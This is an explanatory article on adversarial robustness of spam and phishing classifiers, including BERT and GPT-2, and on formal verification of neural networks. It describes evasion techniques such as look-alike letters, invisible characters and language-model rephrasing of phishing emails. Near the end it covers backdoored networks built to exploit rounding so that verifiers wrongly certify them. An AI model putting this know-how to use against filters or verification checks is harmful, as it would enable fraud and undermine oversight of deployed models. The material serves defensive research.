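In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on seven spam classifiers for text messages. Some edits were visible, such as a misspelling or an extra space in a common spam word. Others inserted invisible characters or replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin one. They sent altered messages between real phones to confirm that both kinds of hidden change survive delivery. The table gives the percentage of spam that each classifier caught.

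| Classifier | Unaltered | Visible edits | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 76.8 | 10.5–18.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Random forest | 61.7 | 12.0–13.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| LightGBM | 62.8 | 8.9–9.9 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| fastText | 96.9 | 70.7–76.3 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| CNN | 85.5 | 35.9–42.6 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| LSTM | 93.9 | 49.7–76.8 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| BERT | 99.0 | 94.1–97.2 | 94.9 | 41.3 |

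Random forest and LightGBM are tree ensembles, and fastText is close to a linear model but uses word embeddings. The last three are neural networks. BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and was pretrained on a large amount of general text.

The first three classifiers did much worse than BERT under every attack. Their lower detection rates before the attacks don't explain this, since the SVM kept less than a quarter of its detections under every attack, while BERT kept 42% under the worst one. However, the sample of messages that the researchers attacked may have been unusually hard for the SVM. It caught 90.5% of spam in the full test set but only 76.8% of the unaltered messages in the sample, which was supposedly random.

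The three weakest classifiers also all record which known words a message contains, so a misspelled keyword is not recorded. BERT splits unfamiliar words into fragments, some of which it may still recognise. This is a difference in the input features, and a simple model can also use better features. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017) describes a logistic regression model that used short sequences of characters and caught a deliberately misspelled insult that a neural network missed. Neural networks also vary widely. Salman and colleagues tested seven publicly available deep-learning spam filters on messages containing invisible characters, and the filters caught between 17.6% and 91.3% of the spam.

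Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, found a similar gap for fraudulent text messages in English and Swahili. They measured F1, a score that combines the share of fraudulent messages caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Under the heaviest character changes, two tree ensembles lost 95% and 99% of their F1, while two transformers lost 15% and 23%. However, the attacks differed. The researchers altered words throughout the message for the classical models, but only up to ten word fragments for the transformers, chosen by how much attention the model gave them. They targeted these fragments to make the transformers' test harder, because untargeted changes had reduced those models' performance by less than 3% in preliminary trials. The test set contained only about 71 fraudulent messages, so the exact percentages are uncertain,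 though chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A third comparison showed almost no gap. In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) trained logistic regression and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognise phishing. They then tested both models on 275 emails from an earlier dataset, whose creators had altered the emails with TextFooler and three similar programs. TextFooler, from 2020, finds the words that most affect a model's output and replaces them with synonyms. Accuracy fell from 98.6% to 64.0% for logistic regression and from 99.0% to 63.6% for DistilBERT, which classified one fewer altered email correctly.

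This is weak evidence that the two models are equally robust. The altered emails predate both models, so the attacks weren't aimed at either. Most of the errors were on legitimate emails, which an attacker would have little reason to disguise as phishing. Of the 112 legitimate emails, logistic regression flagged 78 and DistilBERT flagged 85. Since the researchers didn't test the unaltered originals, some of the drop might be due to an unfamiliar source of mail. Each model also got about 25 emails wrong that the other got right.

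How fragile a model appears also depends heavily on the attack. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), a BERT classifier with 78% accuracy fell to 58% under one word-replacement attack and to 26% under TextFooler. In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues introduced a more exhaustive search, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines the most damaging replacements found so far. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes a newer attack of this kind on two older neural networks and BERT. In one test it cut accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while two rival attacks cut it to 27.6% and 44.3%, although the new attack typically changed nearly twice as many words. BERT's good results on misspelled text messages are therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against a thorough search for harmful synonyms.

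None of these head-to-head comparisons includes a current large language model. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) comes closest to the old spam experiments, but it tests BERT and GPT-2, which date from 2018 and 2019. Adding well-chosen words or sentences to spam fooled both models, and in some cases they flagged no spam at all. The additions worked less reliably at the end of an email, whereas naive Bayes counts a word the same wherever it appears. The networks are therefore still vulnerable to added words, and an attacker can also gain by choosing where to put them.

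### Keyword filters and rephrased messages

Handwritten filters often fail on simple respellings. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reports a conference talk by John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile. He described spammers who put spaces between letters or replace them with digits or symbols. Readers still recognise the word, but a filter that looks for the exact spelling doesn't. A computer can check a filter against a list of such variants, but the list contains only the ones somebody anticipated.

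Paraphrases are much harder to list. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) used a language model to rephrase 600 phishing emails. Gmail's filter missed 11 of the original emails and 117 of the rephrased ones. Misses rose from 33 to 182 for naive Bayes and from 31 to 140 for logistic regression. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) reports that rephrasing also weakens SpamAssassin, which combines handwritten rules with a learned filter.

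These results show that rules and word weights can fail when the wording changes. They don't show whether rules are more or less robust than networks, because none of the head-to-head experiments included a purely handwritten system. A rule-based filter's robustness probably depends mostly on what its rules look for. For example, if a rule blocks messages that contain a particular link, rewording the text around the link would not affect it.

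### Ease of repair

Engineers can easily fix a single missed respelling in a keyword filter because, as Chiticariu and colleagues noted, they can trace errors to particular rules. But the filter needs continual upkeep. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* (2000) argued that handwritten patterns need tuning to each user's mail, which takes time and expertise.

Statistical spam filters can learn to resist an attack from examples of it. Lowd and Meek's strongest attack made a naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and a logistic regression filter 99.9% less. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, and logistic regression was no longer the weaker of the two. The retraining works until spammers find new words, and Lowd and Meek could only hope that filter owners would retrain faster than that.

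Dalvi and colleagues built an improved filter that considers, for each incoming message, which spam messages an attacker might have altered to produce it. It missed 93 spam messages when the attacker added words, about as many as the original filter missed without an attack, and 164 when the attacker used synonyms. But they assumed that the attacker's costs and strategy were known. When the filter and the attacker took turns adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Words that spammers stopped using became useful to them again.

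Nelson and colleagues proposed defending against poisoned training data by measuring how each new message would affect the spam filter before training on it. In a small trial, this method caught every dictionary attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the targeted attacks, whose effects appear only when the targeted email arrives.

Retraining can work just as well on networks. Salman and colleagues retrained BERT on altered messages, and its detection rate for messages with look-alike letters rose from 41.3% to 99.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary messages fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. In another experiment, they retrained it on just two attacks, inserted letters and invisible characters. This also protected it against other kinds of misspelling, which resembled the training examples, but much less against look-alike letters, which work differently. It caught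 only 79.7% of messages containing them.

Some repairs change the input text rather than the model. Chiuseni and colleagues suggest converting look-alike letters to ordinary ones before classification, though they didn't test this. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, corrected spelling and separated joined words before passing emails to their classifiers. On unaltered emails from a later period, this improved the F1 of all five classifiers that used word frequencies, but reduced the F1 of the best classifier, a small neural network that used word embeddings, from 86.6% to 84.4%. Cleaning up the text can remove information that a good classifier was using along with an attacker's changes.

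None of these experiments measured how much work a repair took, so the common belief that rules take less work to fix remains plausible but untested. The systems differ more clearly in how an owner can confirm that a repair worked. After retraining a linear filter, the owner can recalculate the exact worst case over a list of permitted word changes, whereas BERT's 99.5% covers only the altered messages the researchers tried.

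## How a proof of robustness is produced

To cover every message that an attacker could send, and not just the ones that somebody has tried, a verifier has to solve the verification problem. The user supplies a network $f$, a set $X$ of permitted inputs and a set $Y$ of forbidden outputs. The verifier must either show that

$$f(x) \notin Y \ \text{ for every } x \in X,$$

or return an $x$ in $X$ that produces a forbidden output. In the annual competition for verifiers, as Kaulen and colleagues explain, each specification describes what a counterexample would look like. The verifier proves the property by showing that no input fits the description.

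For local robustness, the forbidden outputs are those in which some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. Verifiers usually work with the margin, which is the correct label's score minus a wrong label's score. If the lowest margin over all permitted inputs is above zero, that wrong label always scores below the correct one. Each wrong label has its own margin to check, so a classifier with ten labels has nine.

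Running the network on any permitted input gives an upper bound on the lowest margin, and an attack is a search for an input that brings this bound below zero. A proof needs a lower bound, and the main methods differ in how they calculate it, how close it comes to the true minimum, and how long the calculation takes.

A network small enough to solve by hand shows the differences. Suppose that the attacker controls one number, $x$, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and that the margin is

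$$m(x) = 1.2 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

At most one of the two ReLUs is on for any $x$, so their sum never exceeds 1. The lowest margin is therefore 0.2, and the network is robust. A verifier must prove this with a procedure that also works on networks with thousands of ReLUs.

### Interval bounds

The method that takes the least compute calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ both lie between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the margin is therefore $1.2 - 1 - 1 = -0.8$. Because this is negative, it doesn't prove robustness. The network might be unsafe, or the bound might be too pessimistic, so the verifier has to return "inconclusive".

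In a larger network, the calculation runs through the layers in order. If input $i$ to a layer lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lowest possible value of unit $j$ before its ReLU is

$$b_j + \sum_{w_{ji} > 0} w_{ji}\, l_i + \sum_{w_{ji} < 0} w_{ji}\, u_i .$$

Swapping $l_i$ and $u_i$ gives the highest value, and applying the ReLU to the lowest and highest values gives the range that enters the next layer. The procedure calculates two numbers for each unit, so it takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

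Interval bounds are sound because the ranges include every value a unit can reach. They are often loose because the calculation treats the units as independent. A margin of −0.8 would require $x$ to be 1 for one ReLU and −1 for the other at the same time. In a deep network, errors of this kind can accumulate from layer to layer.

The method also works for word replacements. At each position in a sentence, the verifier can start from the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the permitted words. Most points in the box don't correspond to any word, which makes the bounds looser. But every permitted sentence lies within these boxes, so a positive bound holds for all of them.

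Splitting the range of $x$ at zero gives a proof for the small example. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is exactly 0, so the bound is $1.2 - 1 - 0 = 0.2$. The other half also gives 0.2, so the network is robust over the whole range. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each number in a single 300-number word embedding would produce $2^{300}$ pieces. When dividing a problem between processors, the verifier described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) splits input ranges by default only if the network has at most ten inputs.

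### Linear relaxation

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose that a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ below zero and $u$ above it. Then

$$\alpha z \ \leq\ \text{ReLU}(z)\ \leq\ \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. If the range doesn't cross zero, the ReLU is always on or always off, and no approximation is necessary.

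In the example, both ReLUs have inputs between −1 and 1, so the upper line is $(z+1)/2$. Substituting it for each ReLU gives

$$m(x) \geq 1.2 - \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{-x+1}{2} = 0.2 .$$

The two occurrences of $x$ cancel, and the calculation proves robustness without any splitting.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this idea into a general method called CROWN. It works backwards from the output, layer by layer, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of the weight that follows. This produces a lower bound on the margin that is a single linear function of the input, so the formula for linear models from the complexity section gives its worst case. In effect, CROWN checks a linear model whose margin never exceeds the network's in the neighbourhood.

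CROWN needs a range for every ReLU, which it finds by applying the same procedure to each layer in turn. For a network with $m$ layers of $n$ units, the time grows as $m^2 n^3$, so doubling the width makes the calculation take about eight times as long. On one processor core, CROWN took about a minute for a network with more than 10,000 units. It also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which, like ReLUs, can be enclosed between straight lines.

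Linear bounds improve on interval bounds but are often still inexact. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a network in which one unit receives $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Interval bounds give a maximum of 8 and linear bounds give 7, while the true maximum is 6.

Linear relaxation can also fail to prove a true property. Consider another margin, for the same range of $x$:

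$$m(x) = 0.2 + \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

The first ReLU is never smaller than the second, so the lowest margin is again 0.2. The second ReLU's input lies between −1.5 and 0.5, which makes its upper line $(x+1)/4$. The bound is therefore

$$m(x) \geq 0.2 + \alpha x - \frac{x+1}{4} = -0.05 + (\alpha - 0.25)\,x .$$

The lowest value is −0.8 with $\alpha = 1$, which CROWN's standard rule selects here, and −0.3 with $\alpha = 0$. Later versions adjust $\alpha$ to get the highest bound, which is safe because every choice from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. The best choice here is 0.25, which gives −0.05, still slightly too low. Linear relaxation is sound but incomplete, and more computing time would not change the answer.

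### Branch and bound

In branch and bound, the verifier first calculates a quick bound for the whole problem. If the bound isn't positive, the verifier picks a ReLU that could be either on or off and creates two smaller problems, one for each state. It then calculates a quick bound for each, drops any with a positive bound, and splits the rest again. It stops when no problems remain or when it finds a counterexample.

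Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the margin is a linear function with an exact minimum. The method is therefore complete, as long as the verifier takes account of the conditions that each split imposes on the input. The second example has four cases:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Margin | Lowest value for $x$ from −1 to 1 | Lowest value when $x$ fits the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
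| on | off | $0.2 + x$ | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| on | on | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| off | on | $0.7 - x$ | −0.3 | no such $x$ |

Plain CROWN ignores the conditions, so it could not improve the two negative bounds once there were no ReLUs left to split. Earlier verifiers avoided this problem by passing each case to a linear programming solver, which enforces the conditions but is slow and doesn't run well on graphics processors (GPUs).

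Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the conditions in the quick calculation. In the second row of the table, $x$ is at least 0. Subtracting $\beta x$, for any $\beta$ that isn't negative, can therefore only lower the margin, so

$$m(x) \geq 0.2 + x - \beta x .$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives a bound of 0.2, which is exact. The last row has two conditions, that $x$ is at most 0 and at least 0.5, so it gets two multipliers:

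$$m(x) \geq 0.7 - x + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 (0.5 - x).$$

If $\beta_1 = \beta_2 + 1$, the right-hand side becomes $0.7 + 0.5\beta_2$, and the bound grows without limit as $\beta_2$ increases. This shows that the case contains no inputs, so the verifier can discard it.

Quick bounds matter because a hard problem may need many splits. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness problems for a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour per problem. An older method that used linear programming averaged about 1,000 cases and 2,368 seconds per problem, and ran out of time on 36% of the problems. Their method averaged about 208,000 cases and 118 seconds, and ran out of time on 3%. With a simpler rule for choosing which ReLU to split, the same method averaged about 510,000 cases and 226 seconds.

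The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN uses this approach and is named after the two sets of adjustable numbers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes state-of-the-art complete verifiers as based on branch and bound, run on GPUs with these bounds. According to Kaulen and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN now also adds constraints that rule out some combinations of ReLU states, and can pass smaller networks to an exact solver.

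Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases. If a user stops the search early, the lowest bound among the remaining cases is still valid, but it may be negative.

### Exact solvers

Instead of starting with approximate bounds, a verifier can translate the whole network into constraints and ask a general-purpose solver whether any counterexample satisfies them. One option is mixed-integer programming, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the first example, let $a$ stand for $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and let $\delta$ be 1 if this ReLU is on and 0 if it's off. The constraints are

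$$a \geq 0, \quad a \geq x, \quad a \leq \delta, \quad a \leq x + 1 - \delta, \quad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The constraints force $a$ to be 0 if $\delta$ is 0 and to equal $x$ if $\delta$ is 1. The verifier adds similar constraints for $b = \text{ReLU}(-x)$, then the condition for a counterexample, $1.2 - a - b \leq 0$. If no values satisfy all the constraints, the network is robust.

A solver usually begins by letting $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits on $a$ then gives $2a \leq x + 1$, the same line CROWN uses. The sum $a + b$ can't exceed 1, so no counterexample exists, and the solver finishes without fixing the state of either ReLU. On harder problems it has to fix the values of $\delta$ one at a time, which is another form of branch and bound.

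The constraints for larger networks include bounds on each ReLU's input, and tighter bounds make the problem easier to solve. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a verifier, MIPVerify, that starts with interval bounds and switches to slower, more precise ones only where they could help.

Satisfiability solvers determine whether a set of conditions, such as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", can all hold at once. Ordinary solvers treat each ReLU as a choice between two cases and, as Albarghouthi explains, may have to try every combination. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver of the same name that reduces this work by postponing the choices. It gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output, temporarily allows values that do not match the ReLU function, and corrects these mismatches one by one.

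Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the same two ReLUs as the first example. They ask whether $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ can be at least 0.5 for some $x$ between 0 and 1. All variables start at zero. The solver raises the sum to 0.5 and then sets the first ReLU's output to 0.5 to match. This output no longer matches the ReLU's input, which is still zero, so the solver raises the input to 0.5 too. That requires $x$ to be 0.5, which makes the second ReLU's input −0.5 and leaves its output at zero. All the constraints now hold, so the solver has found its answer without splitting into cases. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing it several times, and five repairs worked well in practice.

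The researchers tested Reluplex on networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each, which advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They posed eight simple questions with a limit of four hours each. Of four general-purpose satisfiability solvers, two answered none and the other two answered two each. A commercial mixed-integer solver answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. After it split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the states of the rest often followed automatically.

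Proof time still rose steeply with the size of the neighbourhood. For one input, Reluplex proved local robustness in six seconds when each number could change by 0.01, but took 14,560 seconds, about four hours, when each could change by 0.1.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, uses a newer search procedure by default. The procedure adds up how far each ReLU's output is from the correct value for its input, and tries to reduce the total to zero. Marabou also computes CROWN-style bounds each time it reaches a new case, so exact solvers and bound-based verifiers now share many components.

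Marabou can also produce a certificate that another program can check. In the first example, a counterexample with $x \geq 0$ would need $x \geq 1.2$, but the permitted range requires $x \leq 1$. Combining the two inequalities gives $0 \geq 0.2$, which is false. A certificate lists the cases the solver examined and shows how the constraints in each one combine to give such a contradiction. Checking it takes only arithmetic, so a user doesn't have to trust the search program. But the certificate may be very long if there were many cases. Wu and colleagues also say the option doesn't yet work with some of Marabou's features, including parallel solving.

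Some methods work backward from a forbidden output to the inputs that produce it. In the first example, the margin is zero or lower when $x$ is at most −1.2 or at least 1.2, and no permitted input falls in either range. Exact versions of these methods also have to handle an exponential number of cases. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's network has only two hidden layers with two ReLUs each, but the calculation produces four regions after one layer and 16 after the next.

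### Training networks for easier proofs

A quick verifier can fail to prove that a robust network is robust, as the interval bound of −0.8 shows. Certified training tries to prevent this by including the verifier's calculation in training. Besides reducing the network's error on each example, as ordinary training does, it adjusts the weights to reduce an upper bound on the worst error in a neighbourhood of the example. To calculate this bound, the training program replaces the correct label's score with its lower bound and every other score with its upper bound. Since the bounds depend on the weights in a simple way, the usual training methods can improve them. Training typically starts with tiny neighbourhoods and enlarges them gradually.

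Huang and colleagues used interval bounds to train text classifiers this way, and Jia and colleagues did the same for the network they designed to be easy to verify. This is why Jia and colleagues' two bounds on accuracy under attack were nearly equal for that network but far apart for the one trained on random word swaps.

In the first example, training might halve the effect of both ReLUs:

$$m(x) = 1.2 - 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

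The interval bound rises from −0.8 to 0.2, so the method that takes the least computation now proves robustness. But the network also responds less to its input, with the margin varying by only 0.5 over the permitted range instead of 1. If the network needed that sensitivity to tell some inputs apart, it will make more mistakes on ordinary data.

Certified training usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Part of the loss may be unavoidable, since a network that must give the same label throughout a large neighbourhood can't draw fine distinctions within it. The rest comes from loose bounds, because training penalises weights that make a proof difficult even if they don't make the network vulnerable. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that many weights had shrunk to exactly zero in networks trained with an earlier certified method.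 They believe this is why those networks did worse than their own, which had the same architecture, for all but the smallest neighbourhoods. Tighter bounds during training would reduce these unnecessary penalties, but they take longer to calculate and can be harder to optimise.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid analysing the network's layers at all. Their method, randomized smoothing, builds a new classifier $g$ from an existing one, $f$. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs $f$ on all of them, and returns the most common label. In mathematical terms,

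$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \ P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\eta$ is normally distributed noise and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation in each coordinate.

A small change to $x$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of the cloud stays where it was and the vote can't change much. Suppose that $f$ gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ returns the same label for every change smaller than

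$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. For a colour image, a change of length 1 could move one pixel value from 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by 8 each.

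With noise of 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.99 and 0.01 for the runner-up, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 2.326 and −2.326. The radius is

$$R = 0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16 .$$

To prove the formula, the researchers asked which $f$ would lose the most votes when an attacker moves the input in a given direction. The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to that direction. In the two-label case, after a move of length $d$, such a classifier still gives the original label with probability

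$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a move of length 1 reduces this probability from 99% to about 63%, so the original label still wins. A move of length 1.16 ties the vote. Every other $f$ with the same starting probabilities gives the original label at least as high a probability after a move of the same length. Because this $f$ ties at 1.16, no method that uses only the starting probabilities could guarantee a larger radius.

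The formula makes no assumptions about $f$, so the method works with networks far too large for the verifiers described above. But $f$ has to classify noisy inputs well, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides details. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the smoothed classifiers' ordinary accuracy was 67% with noise of 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.

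For text, one could add noise to the embeddings. The guarantee would then cover a ball in embedding space, so it would cover a word replacement only if the new word's embedding lies within the ball.

#### The guarantee is statistical

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the researchers estimate it. Their procedure first runs $f$ on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. It then runs $f$ on 100,000 new copies and calculates a lower limit for that label's probability with 99.9% confidence. The upper limit for every other label's probability is one minus this lower limit. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies in the example received the winning label, the lower limit would be slightly below 0.99, and the radius would be just under 1.15 instead of 1.16. If the lower limit is one half or less, the procedure gives no guarantee.

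The sampling also limits the certified radius to about $3.8\sigma$, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky noise, so we should expect no more than about ten such errors among 10,000 certificates. More computation can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

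The guarantee applies only to $g$, so if $f$ is deployed alone, an attacker may still be able to fool it with a tiny change. Deploying $g$ means taking a vote for every input, which is slower but manageable. A vote among 100 copies of an ImageNet photograph took 0.15 seconds. A vote that small is sometimes too close to call. When Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of returning the wrong winner, the classifier declined to answer for 12% of photographs with 100 copies per vote and 1% with 10,000. An attacker could make it decline much more often by causing close votes, even with changes inside the certified radius.

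### What a successful run proves

If a sound verifier succeeds on the "romp" sentence, it has proved that the given network, with its current weights, gives "positive" the highest score for every sentence the attacker can form from the list of permitted synonyms. No attack of that kind can succeed, however much the attacker knows or however long the search lasts. Incomplete verifiers fail to find a proof more often than complete ones, but the proofs they do find are just as strong.

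The proof is about the network as a mathematical function, but rounding errors can make the program people run behave differently. The proof also relies on a person's judgement that "positive" is the right label for all the permitted sentences. Randomized smoothing instead shows, with at least 99.9% confidence, that an exact vote over all possible noise would have the same winner at every point less than $R$ from the original input.

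## Why a verified network can still be attacked

A proof of robustness protects a working system only if the verifier has no relevant bugs, the deployed program behaves like the mathematical function in the proof, and attackers use only inputs that the proof covers. Published experiments have shown that each of these conditions can fail.

### Bugs in the verifier

Even when a verification method is sound, the verifier is a large program that may implement it wrongly. If a verifier wrongly declares a network robust, only a counterexample can expose the mistake, and on difficult problems nobody may be able to find one. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other entrant found a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound.

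In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) catch such errors by training networks to contain planted counterexamples. They generated random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers and gave each a random label. For half of the inputs, they picked a random point near the edge of the permitted neighbourhood and trained the network to misclassify it, while using adversarial training to teach the network to classify the rest of the neighbourhood correctly. They planted no counterexamples for the other half, so a verifier could not score well by always answering "unsafe".

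The researchers then attacked the networks and discarded every problem in which an attack succeeded. One attack followed the gradient for 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points. That left 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks. They were hard to find because the misclassified regions were tiny. In one network with 25 inputs, each of which could change by up to 0.5, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 away from a correctly classified point. A cube extending that far in each direction would fill about one part in $10^{82}$ of the neighbourhood.

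Three well-known verifiers wrongly declared networks safe that contained planted counterexamples. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in one of their two modes, each gave false proofs for all ten planted counterexamples in two of the networks. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 in three others. The 2024 version of Marabou and a fourth verifier, PyRAT, gave no false proofs, but neither could handle the vision transformers.

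The errors of alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both networks contained an average-pooling layer, which slides a small window across an image and averages the values inside it. A software library used by both verifiers treated the window as always moving by exactly its own width. The library's developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases. Until then, agreement between the two verifiers would have looked like independent confirmation, even though both relied on the same faulty code. Marabou's developers suspected that its error came from how it worked with a commercial solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

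More recent results are better. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) included 60 problems of this type. Five tools each proved 14 of them safe, and the best found valid counterexamples for 45 others. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT eight times and alpha-beta-CROWN once. These penalties may have been for faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs, since the organisers penalise both. Across the main part of the competition, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 problems with that single penalty. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 3,108 with none. These error counts are minimums, since nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance.

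Marabou can produce a proof certificate, which a separate program can check to catch errors in the search. However, certificates can be long, and Marabou can't yet produce them when solving in parallel. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs from every entrant as a longer-term goal. Certificates would not necessarily have caught the pooling bug, because a checker that used the same faulty library to interpret the network would have accepted a valid proof about the wrong function.

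### Rounding in the deployed program

Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, while computers store numbers with limited precision. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. Above $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even whole numbers, so adding 1 to $2^{24}$ gives $2^{24}$. As a result, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of operations also matters, because $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ is 1 in both formats.

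These errors can invalidate a proof about a single unit. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the sigmoid:

$$\text{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{|x| + 1}.$$

In exact arithmetic, a larger $x$ always gives a larger result. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A proof that assumes the function never decreases would therefore be wrong about the program, though only by a very small amount.

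Attackers can make such discrepancies much larger if they supply the network. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited differences in precision between a verifier and a deployed network, and Zombori and colleagues built a network that caused numerical errors inside the verifier's own solver. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) extended this work with networks whose behaviour depends on the computer that runs them.

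They started with an accurate classifier of handwritten digits and added a unit that detects how the computer does arithmetic. One version calculates

$$\underbrace{1 + 1 + \cdots + 1}_{512} + \omega - \omega,$$

where $\omega$ is $2^{24}$ for 32-bit arithmetic. From left to right, the total is 512. If the computer starts with $\omega$, each 1 vanishes in rounding and the total is 0. The researchers connected this unit to a backdoor, a hidden part of the network that changes its labels when the total is 0. Programs often add numbers in different orders because graphics processors divide long sums among many parallel units.

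A network with a simpler detector, which responded to numerical precision, classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another detector responded to the order in which numbers were added. On a graphics processor running the machine-learning library PyTorch, the network with this detector had an accuracy of 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at once.

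Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of eight verification methods, including several whose developers had allowed for rounding. All ten missed the precision backdoor and the hardest order backdoor. Six missed an intermediate order backdoor, and none missed the easiest. The hardest order backdoor is a weaker threat than this suggests, because it did not activate in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. The precision backdoor is more worrying, because nine of the ten configurations used 64-bit arithmetic, whereas the main machine-learning libraries default to 32-bit.

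The attack requires control over the network's weights, so it mainly threatens people who verify a network that somebody else built. An attacker who can only edit inputs has to make do with ordinary rounding errors. If rounding can change each score by at most $\delta$, any proved margin above $2\delta$ still holds in the deployed program. One can bound the error for a sum of $n$ numbers, whatever the order, by roughly

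$$(n-1) \times 2^{-24} \times \sum_i |x_i|,$$

provided that the hardware performs every addition in 32 bits. For 512 numbers between −1 and 1, this is at most about 0.016. For the backdoor above, it is about 1,026, which is more than the sum itself and would reveal that the result can't be trusted. But like interval bounds, such error bounds can grow from layer to layer until they are too loose to be useful.

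#### Remedies for rounding errors

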